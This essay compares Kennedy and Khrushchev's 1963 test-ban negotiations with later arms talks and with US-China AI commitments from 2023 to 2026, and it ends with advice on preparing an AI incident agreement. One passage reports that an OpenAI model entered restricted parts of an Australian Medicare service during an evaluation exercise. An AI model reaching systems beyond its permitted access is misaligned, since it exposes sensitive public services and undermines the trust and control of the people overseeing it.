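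Danhui Li and Yafeng Xia, whose research is discussed in The Diplomat's *Beijing ‘Lost’ the Sino-Soviet Split, But That Didn’t Matter in the End* (2016), also emphasise the competition for leadership of the communist movement, which fits Harriman's version better than Mrs Gromyko's.

This research suggests an explanation for the timing. The quarrel was already serious in August 1962, when Khrushchev refused the partial ban, so its existence alone explains little. But while he still hoped to make peace with Mao, a treaty with Washington would have hurt his chances. The Chinese government had sent him three memoranda objecting to Soviet talks with the Americans on nuclear weapons, the last of them on 6 June 1963, according to Hughes. Once Khrushchev gave up on reconciliation, he had little reason to heed the objection, and the treaty became useful against Mao.

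The dates fit this account closely. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang 2020) records that Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send their envoys in the second half of June or the first half of July, and that Khrushchev proposed 15 July. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping arrived in Moscow on 5 July for talks on ideology. Taiwan Today, a publication hostile to both communist governments, describes the delegation's reception as chilly. On 14 July the Soviet party published an open letter attacking the Chinese position. Harriman began work the next day, and the Chinese left on 20 July.

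Selvage writes in *Poland and the Sino-Soviet Rift, 1963-1965* that the Chinese took the simultaneous negotiations as an affront. That same month, Khrushchev proposed admitting Mongolia to the Warsaw Pact, which the Polish foreign ministry saw as directed against China. He dropped the idea when Poland and other allies objected. Gomułka also thought Khrushchev should have consulted Peking before concluding the test ban, but Khrushchev went ahead with it.

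Isolating China proved harder than signing the treaty. On 31 July China responded by proposing the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a conference of heads of government, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Two weeks later Foreign Minister Chen Yi urged Pakistan's ambassador to help expose the treaty as a "fraud", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam had joined China in formally refusing to sign, but that other Asian governments, including Nepal and Ceylon, were slow to approve the treaty for fear of angering China.

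On this evidence, the quarrel with China explains Khrushchev's change of mind at least as well as Kennedy's speech does. The two may also have reinforced each other. Khrushchev needed to show other communists that peaceful coexistence with the West brought results, and a friendly speech by an American president would have helped him do that.

### Other subjects in the same months

Kennedy and Khrushchev used the leaders' channel for several other subjects that year. If it had been the main cause of the speed, it should have produced results on those too.

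Kennedy cared most about China. He told the National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a test ban was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, and he later called this the "whole reason" for a ban. Wang's thesis describes Kennedy's attempts to get Soviet help. Kennedy spoke to Kuznetsov in January, and Kuznetsov replied that the Soviet Union could not speak for other socialist countries. Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev in April, and Bundy and Rusk raised it with Dobrynin in May. All of them got evasive answers.

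After the first day in Moscow, Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme himself or accept American action. Harriman was able to ask on 26 July, and Khrushchev told him that he "was not concerned at all" and that having nuclear weapons would make the Chinese more restrained. China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964.

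Khrushchev may have had little help to give on China, and no private letter or trusted envoy could have made up for that. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, predicted in October 1962 that the Soviet government was unlikely to gain enough leverage to change China's mind, according to Burr and Montford.

Meanwhile, the regular forum in Geneva produced its own agreement. Messages between the leaders during the Cuban crisis had taken hours to encode, send and translate. American delegates proposed a direct line in December 1962, and the Soviet delegation accepted it in early April. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the Hot Line agreement on 20 June 1963. It provided for a teleprinter circuit by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Neither leader sent a special envoy. Tsarapkin had spent years in Geneva resisting Western terms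 for a test ban, but he was evidently able to conclude an agreement when his government wanted one.

| Subject | How the leaders took part | Who wanted an agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-environment ban | Letters, a speech and envoys | Both, by July 1963 | Text in 11 days |
| Inspections | Letters, then Harriman and Khrushchev in person | Both at first, on incompatible terms | Khrushchev withdrew his offer |
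| Non-aggression pact | Khrushchev proposed it to the envoys himself | The Soviet Union | A promise to consult allies |
| China's bomb | Kennedy, Harriman and others raised it repeatedly | The United States | No agreement |
| Hot line | Delegates in Geneva negotiated it | Both | Agreement signed on 20 June |

The results tracked what the two governments wanted much more closely than they tracked the leaders' channel. Khrushchev announced 13 days before the talks opened that he would accept a partial ban, and the Soviet delegates accepted the hot line in principle more than two months before Tsarapkin signed. This evidence predates the agreements, so the argument avoids the circularity of inferring what the Soviets wanted from what they signed. A more serious objection is that contact between leaders can change what they want. The letters and the speech may have done that to some extent, though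 plainly not on inspections or China.

The hot line also gives a rough idea of how long the regular delegates in Geneva might have needed for the test ban. They took about eleven weeks to finish the hot line agreement after the Soviet side accepted it in principle. Harriman and Gromyko finished the test ban treaty a little over three weeks after the East Berlin speech. The hot line was simpler and did not need the Senate's consent, so the treaty would presumably have taken the Geneva delegates longer than eleven weeks. Gromyko's demand for a non-aggression pact could have added more time, since no American delegate there had Harriman's standing to refuse it on the spot. It seems plausible that the leaders' channel saved two to six months, though this is only a guess from one comparison.

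Those months could have mattered because Kennedy was killed on 22 November 1963. A treaty still under negotiation then would have passed to a new president with an election less than a year away.

### Kissinger and Dobrynin, 1971–72

American and Soviet delegations opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in Helsinki in November 1969. By the end of 1970 they were stuck on which weapons to limit. Moscow wanted to limit only defences against missiles, and Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took up the problem privately with Dobrynin, who was still ambassador. In about four months they agreed that the two governments would negotiate a treaty on defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. The governments announced this compromise on 20 May. Gerard Smith, the head of the American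 delegation, learned of it only shortly before the announcement.

Kissinger had meanwhile made the mistake of telling Dobrynin that Washington could accept a freeze with or without submarine missiles. The Joint Chiefs and Smith wanted them included, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly and the United States was not adding any. Smith then had to argue for including them after Kissinger had already treated them as optional.

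In April 1972 Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow and accepted a Soviet proposal that allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern submarines and 950 missiles, well above what it then had in service. The American limits were 44 and 710. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the agreements on 26 May, two and a half years after the talks began. The delegations had written most of the treaty on missile defences and were still finishing the agreement on offensive weapons that day.

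The leader channel broke a deadlock here, as it had in 1963. But Kissinger, much like Dean with Kuznetsov, worked without the specialists who would have caught the problem. Congress approved the agreements and, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

### Reykjavik, 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed a quick meeting in a letter to President Ronald Reagan in September 1986. They met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October and talked for about ten hours. Their advisers had expected a preparatory meeting, but the two men discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and then all nuclear weapons.

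Reagan and Gorbachev left without an agreement because of one condition. Gorbachev insisted on confining the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence, to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan had not consulted the Joint Chiefs about abolishing ballistic missiles, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was alarmed when she heard how far he had been willing to go.

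Officials achieved more that weekend than the leaders did in their final session. Paul Nitze, who had helped prepare the Harriman mission, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, worked through the night with their teams. They agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. Both limits are in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which Gorbachev signed with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, on 31 July 1991.

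That was almost five years after Reykjavik. The treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles came sooner, on 8 December 1987, after Gorbachev stopped making it depend on limits to missile defence. Gromyko had rescued the test ban in the same way, by dropping its link to the non-aggression pact.

The Reykjavik meeting didn't produce a treaty within days, but it was a success if one counts a treaty reached fourteen months later. Both later treaties required detailed rules for on-site inspection, which the leaders had no time to write in Reykjavik, whereas Harriman's treaty needed no such rules.

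### Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days later, with comparable cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

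Bush and a few advisers had prepared the announcement in about three weeks. They included the defense secretary and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had wanted for some time to get rid of nuclear artillery. Bush therefore had military support from the beginning, which Kennedy had lacked in June 1963. Bush telephoned Gorbachev about the plan before he announced it.

Both governments withdrew thousands of weapons, using a method similar to the one Osgood had proposed. The withdrawals remain one of the largest reductions in nuclear forces. START, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate.

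Bush and Gorbachev also had an unusual reason to hurry. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the question of who controlled Soviet weapons, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Neither leader had much use for the weapons he was giving up.

Bush and Gorbachev saved time in 1991 by announcing their nuclear cuts without a treaty, but this meant that no inspectors could confirm them. American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out all of its cuts. Either government could also reverse its decision without notice. The 1958 testing moratorium had the same weakness, and in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing two days after announcing that it would. Harriman's treaty took longer than the 1991 exchange, but under it each party had a legal obligation to the others.

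### What scholars find

Political scientists who study meetings between leaders mostly agree that they affect how the leaders judge one another. Marcus Holmes draws on neuroscience in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) to argue that people who meet can read each other's intentions in ways that written messages do not allow. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo found that American and British leaders relied heavily on personal impressions when assessing their adversaries, while intelligence agencies paid more attention to military capabilities.

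Leaders can come away from a meeting with the wrong impression. According to Wang, Kennedy came home from Vienna in 1961 believing that the Soviet Union and China were on "very good" terms. Khrushchev had defended the Chinese position throughout the meeting, and Bohlen saw "no hint" of a split. By December, American planners were saying that the conflict between the two countries, which would later help Kennedy get a treaty, had reached a critical stage.

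Kennedy and Khrushchev never met again, so research on face-to-face meetings applies to 1963 mainly through Harriman. He judged Khrushchev correctly on the non-aggression pact on the first day, but he learned very little on China despite having the same access.

Studies of secret channels reach mixed conclusions. Anthony Wanis-St. John, who has written mainly about Israeli and Palestinian negotiations, finds that back channels help the parties reach early breakthroughs because they keep opponents out and let each side explore concessions without committing itself. But the people left out may later obstruct the agreement, and negotiators who get used to secrecy put off winning them over. Richard Moss, in *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow* (2017), judges the Kissinger–Dobrynin channel useful as a supplement to ordinary diplomacy rather than a replacement. The test ban fits both findings reasonably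 well. Kennedy kept the Joint Chiefs out of the talks and secured their support afterwards by promising vigorous underground testing.

All this research is prone to a bias in which cases get studied, because successful secret talks become famous and many failed ones leave few traces. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in a 1990 article how badly this kind of bias can mislead. If researchers look only at successes, any feature the successes share, such as private letters or trusted envoys, may seem to be the cause, even when the failures shared it too.

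Some studies deliberately include failures. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, counts the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a case that began as a success and ended as a failure. CNA attributes the failure to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other to the public. Kennedy faced the first two problems again in 1963, and the treaty's narrower scope eased both.

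Leaders had already tried and failed to resolve the test ban dispute at the Paris summit of 1960, at the Vienna meeting of 1961, and in letters about inspections in the winter of 1962 to 1963. The Moscow talks were at least the fourth attempt, and the first where Khrushchev had said publicly in advance that he would accept a treaty the West had already offered.

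## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI since 2023

American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI in at least five meetings since November 2023 but have signed nothing on it, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev's exchanges led to a treaty whose text senators could examine in detail. The presidents' commitments on AI appear in readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, and in American officials' remarks to reporters. Most of these commitments are one sentence long, and the two governments' accounts sometimes differ.

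### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. They spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024, and on 14 May officials from both countries met in Geneva for a day. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

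The delegations issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

The two governments took six months to get from the leaders' decision at Woodside to this one session. In 1963, Harriman met Khrushchev five weeks after Kennedy announced the talks. The United States and China cooperated a little more at the United Nations in 2024, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but such resolutions are not binding.

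### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, a year after their Woodside meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

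An official Chinese summary of the meeting made much the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. This makes the Lima commitment one of the better documented ones, since Chinese officials could easily have left it out.

That day, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches, and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing. When the reporter suggested that he must have negotiated the sentence in advance, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement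 today."

Sullivan did not say who had drafted it. His staff and that of Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, probably did, since the two men usually prepared their leaders' meetings and had met in Beijing that August.

At the multilateral conference in Seoul in September 2024, Chinese diplomats turned down roughly what Xi accepted from Biden about two months later. As with Khrushchev's reversal on the partial test ban, only the leader could make this change. But the Seoul text dealt with military AI in general, and China may have objected to other parts of it.

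The commitment required almost nothing new of the United States. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China conceded slightly more by joining a statement on nuclear weapons, since it had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, so presumably neither leader had to cancel any existing plans.

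Timing may also have helped. NPR reported that Biden wanted to cement his gains with Xi before Donald Trump took office in January 2025 (WUTC, 2024). Xi could let a departing president have a success while giving up very little.

### What the Lima sentence leaves open

Biden and Xi did not define "human control". Software could interpret the radar data, recommend a strike and draft the order, and a president could approve it a few minutes later. The president would arguably have controlled the decision, even though it rested almost entirely on the software's output.

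The sentence is also narrower than the American policy of 2022, which also covered actions that inform the decision, such as early warning of a missile attack. An AI mistake in early warning might be a greater danger than a machine with launch authority, because militaries are more likely to use AI for early warning. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still decide whether to fire, but on false information.

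Neither government offered a way to check compliance. Unlike a nuclear test above ground, the software in a nuclear command system produces no signal that a foreign government could detect. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret equipment either country owns, and the operators could change the software after the inspectors left. Khrushchev refused much less intrusive inspections, so it is hard to imagine Xi or an American president agreeing to these.

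The commitment also has no legal force. Either government can drop it without notice, as the Soviet government could drop its testing moratorium in 1961. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." Trump took office 65 days later. None of the eight items in the Chinese government's list of outcomes from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 repeats the Lima commitment. Both governments may still honour it, but it is not clear that the Trump administration regards it as its own.

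Sullivan defended the sentence as a first step. He argued that one has to start with basic principles, and that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in this area. His defence is fair if other steps follow, and the next one took about a year and a half.

### Beijing in May 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the visit as probably the first of four meetings between the two men that year. At the state dinner Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, which gave their officials a deadline.

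Both governments adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese officials had introduced. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the presidents agreed to build such a relationship. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed on keeping nuclear weapons from Iran and on denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports. An American report of what Xi agreed to is therefore weak evidence until Chinese officials repeat it.

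The leaders' agreement on AI in Beijing is vague. On 24 July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to implement the "important consensus" the two heads of state had reached on AI. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports his remarks but does not describe the consensus. Lin also called diplomacy between heads of state "irreplaceable" in guiding the relationship, which suggests the ministry did not expect to get far on AI without Xi.

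Assessments of the Beijing meeting varied. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising and that the visit had helped make the approach to the subject more pragmatic. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, American specialists and others discussed what the editors called the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without settling the main conflicts.

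CSIS suggests that Xi might still agree to talk about AI because the Chinese government wanted to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. An AI agreement that required few concessions would have served those aims whatever Xi thought about the risks.

### Bessent's proposal in Manhattan

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning official talks on AI, the first under Trump. Asia Times (2026) said the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would probably top the agenda in September. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They expected the Americans to tighten controls on China anyway.

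Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, suggested on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, that the American and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency" with each other. He presented the idea as a means of communication and did not claim that it resembled a treaty.

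Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. All four worked mainly on trade or finance. Their staffs continued the talks on Monday and may have included people who knew more about AI. Bessent was the closest to a special envoy on AI, since he prepared the summit and reported to Trump. But he had to deal with tariffs and critical minerals as well as AI, whereas Harriman had gone to Moscow chiefly to get a test ban, with lawyers who could draft one.

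Greer said the talks excluded American export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. China had been asking the United States for years to reconsider the controls, and Xi had complained about them to Biden in Lima.

Chinese officials did not publicly respond to the proposal. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Stanciuc, the two sides agreed to meet again on AI but set no date, place or format.

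### Two announcements of the same channel

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of 24 September. In a post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China’s position also." However, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same day that Xi had urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

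After the summit, the American and Chinese governments both announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit shortly before midnight in Washington on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list of outcomes on 26 September. On the afternoon of 25 September, before either document appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

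*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the two texts together.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
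| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | The two countries "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |

The texts are so similar that officials must have worked on them together, but the officials did not settle on a name for the subject. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), while the Chinese government used only "AI".

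The difference may only reflect a courtesy that Xi showed Trump and did not repeat in the Chinese press. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so someone who took the American text literally could conclude that no incident involving today's models has to be reported. Harriman and Gromyko compared single words in English and Russian to catch differences like this.

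The American and Chinese governments had agreed only to establish a channel for AI incidents, and their agreement was less detailed than even the 1963 hot line agreement. The second announcement came six days after Bessent's proposal. Harriman's negotiations in Moscow took longer, but they produced a finished text.

*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the version of the list from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts AI seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Below the eight items, it adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, a promise that may matter more in a crisis.

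Some American officials wanted to keep the new dialogue small. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI but that such diplomacy could not be "allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. If Kratsios's view prevails, the dialogue will have no authority to set rules for either country, and Xi's requests for safeguards will have to go through Trump himself.

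### Who would send an alert, and when

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. This had not changed seven weeks later, on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

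Five days later, in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the same reporter found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover safeguards for advanced AI and incident alerts. He also said the American side would raise checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in the Chinese government's public summary.

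An incident in Australia shows why the threshold is difficult. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reported that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the same model had entered a Chinese health service. The Australian incident did almost no damage, but a Chinese official who discovered a foreign system in a government network could reasonably have suspected espionage.

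The case also shows that, whatever channel the governments use, the United States can send a prompt warning only if the company responsible has told it what happened. Neither government has said how its laboratories would report to the people who run the channel.

Even a government that knows of an incident may not want to report it, because doing so would reveal that one of the country's models had escaped control, and perhaps something about what the model could do. An American or Chinese leader might delay to hide a weakness, the reason Khrushchev gave for refusing inspectors. But a government that expected the other side to find out anyway would probably prefer to explain first.

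In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued for agreeing on details. According to EconoTimes, he supported the comparison with Cold War crisis contacts but argued that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. They might therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, and a warning would not help much if the recipient thought it was a cover story.

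Others see value in the contact itself. Kelly and colleagues called in their article's title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) agreed that the summit produced no major breakthrough but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the governments begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder this.

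LaRoche's objection seems stronger for now, because the benefits of a habit depend on people meeting, and by 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. It is early to call this a failure. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade. Greer described it as operational in September, and it held its first meeting on 13 November. If officials take as long over AI, the incident channel will not be working until about March 2027.

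### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier the American government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies could use by renting computing power from foreign data centres. Xi still went ahead with the meeting and raised AI.

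Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said "we didn’t get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

This still differed from Trump's position on 24 September, when he had wanted to leave AI where it was. Xi may have persuaded him, which would support the idea that meetings can change what leaders want. But prominent Americans had also been calling for stricter rules on AI for months, and Trump may have been responding to them.

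In Xinhua's account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked both countries to strengthen communication and coordination on the security risks of AI and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua did not mention guardrails or any agreement about military AI.

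The claim of an agreement on military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China, that it was among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in ways that would have quite different effects.

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
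|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military use of AI, however small, including a single drone choosing a target |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions only, though throughout their course |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a large operation, but not what AI does afterwards |

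The first version would be a serious restriction. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, so a strict reading might affect equipment in service. The last version would change very little, since no government is known to be planning to let software start a war. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima, because it covers a person who only watches a screen.

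Bessent may have described a real understanding that Chinese officials preferred not to publicize. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, which the Americans then applied to weapons. Xinhua's account of Xi's words fits either possibility. Dean's talks with Kuznetsov left a similar uncertainty. Until a Chinese official confirms some version of Bessent's claim, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a conversation.

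Nobody has made the understanding more precise since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The two statements can both be true, because a government can race to build better models and still bar them from launching a war, much as the test ban treaty left both sides free to keep testing underground. The AI commitments have so far not restricted the race, which probably explains why the leaders could agree on them while still disputing chips.

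### Before the Miami meeting

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues. AI could come up again, but Stan reports that the American government has asked the G20 not to govern it, so a broad G20 text on AI looks unlikely. A more realistic result would be a date for the dialogue or the names of the offices that will run the channel.

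Preparation times in the table below are approximate, because neither government has published when its officials began work on each commitment.

| Commitment | Preparation time | Form | Evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | Not public | Leaders' understanding | One day of talks in Geneva, six months later |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | At most a year after Woodside; about two months after China refused the Seoul text | A sentence in the White House readout, echoed in the Chinese summary | None public, and no means of checking |
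| "Important consensus" on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Not public | Described by a Chinese spokesman, without details | Officials discussed AI in September |
| AI dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | About two months after the first reports of planned talks | Matching items in separate American and Chinese lists | No date announced by 17 November |
| AI incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Six days after Bessent's proposal | Matching items in separate American and Chinese lists | Still in development on 12 November; no public staffing or threshold |
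| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Not public; eight weeks after the Washington summit | Trump's television interview | None; the leaders did not define them |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Not public; eight weeks after the Washington summit | Bessent's television interview; Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi on human control | None; neither side had explained it by 28 November |

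## How to prepare a short AI negotiation on the 1963 pattern

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up an AI incident channel but have not published any rules for it. An envoy could probably settle those rules in two weeks, provided someone writes the text beforehand. No envoy, however skilled, could conclude something as ambitious as a limit on training large models in that time.

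### Five questions before the envoy leaves

Most of the conditions that let Harriman negotiate quickly were already in place when he landed in Moscow. An official can check for the same conditions by asking five questions.

- Do both leaders want the agreement? Matching texts from the two governments are good evidence, and one side's readout is not.
- Is there a draft? Harriman's had articles, and officials from two governments had already argued over them.
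- Can each side check compliance by its own means, as both could in 1963 by sampling the air?
- Can the negotiators leave out what they cannot agree on and still have something worth signing?
- Can each leader deliver at home? Kennedy needed the Senate and the Joint Chiefs. An AI agreement also depends on private companies.

If either leader does not want the agreement, the official should advise against sending anyone. If only the draft is missing, the mission should wait until officials have written one. Weak verification matters less where a government would gain little by cheating, but it should rule out any agreement that requires a government to give up an important advantage. These rules of thumb come largely from one success, so they are more useful for identifying a premature mission than for predicting whether a mission will succeed.

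The answers in the table are judgements on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| | Incident notification | No AI authority over nuclear launch | Shared pre-release tests | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders want it | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| A draft exists | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Each side can check alone | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disputes can be left out | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
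| Leaders can deliver at home | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

### Incident notification

Both governments put the incident channel in their September lists, which is stronger evidence of interest than there is for any other candidate. Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

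Several researchers have published plans for such an agreement, but none is written out in articles. Ruhl (2024) looked to the past for a model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modeled on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with subgroups that include industry representatives. An envoy could not set all of this up in two weeks, but could finish the notification procedures. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the same American institute, IAPS, describes a "lightweight, but formalized" mechanism that is closer to the right size for a short negotiation.

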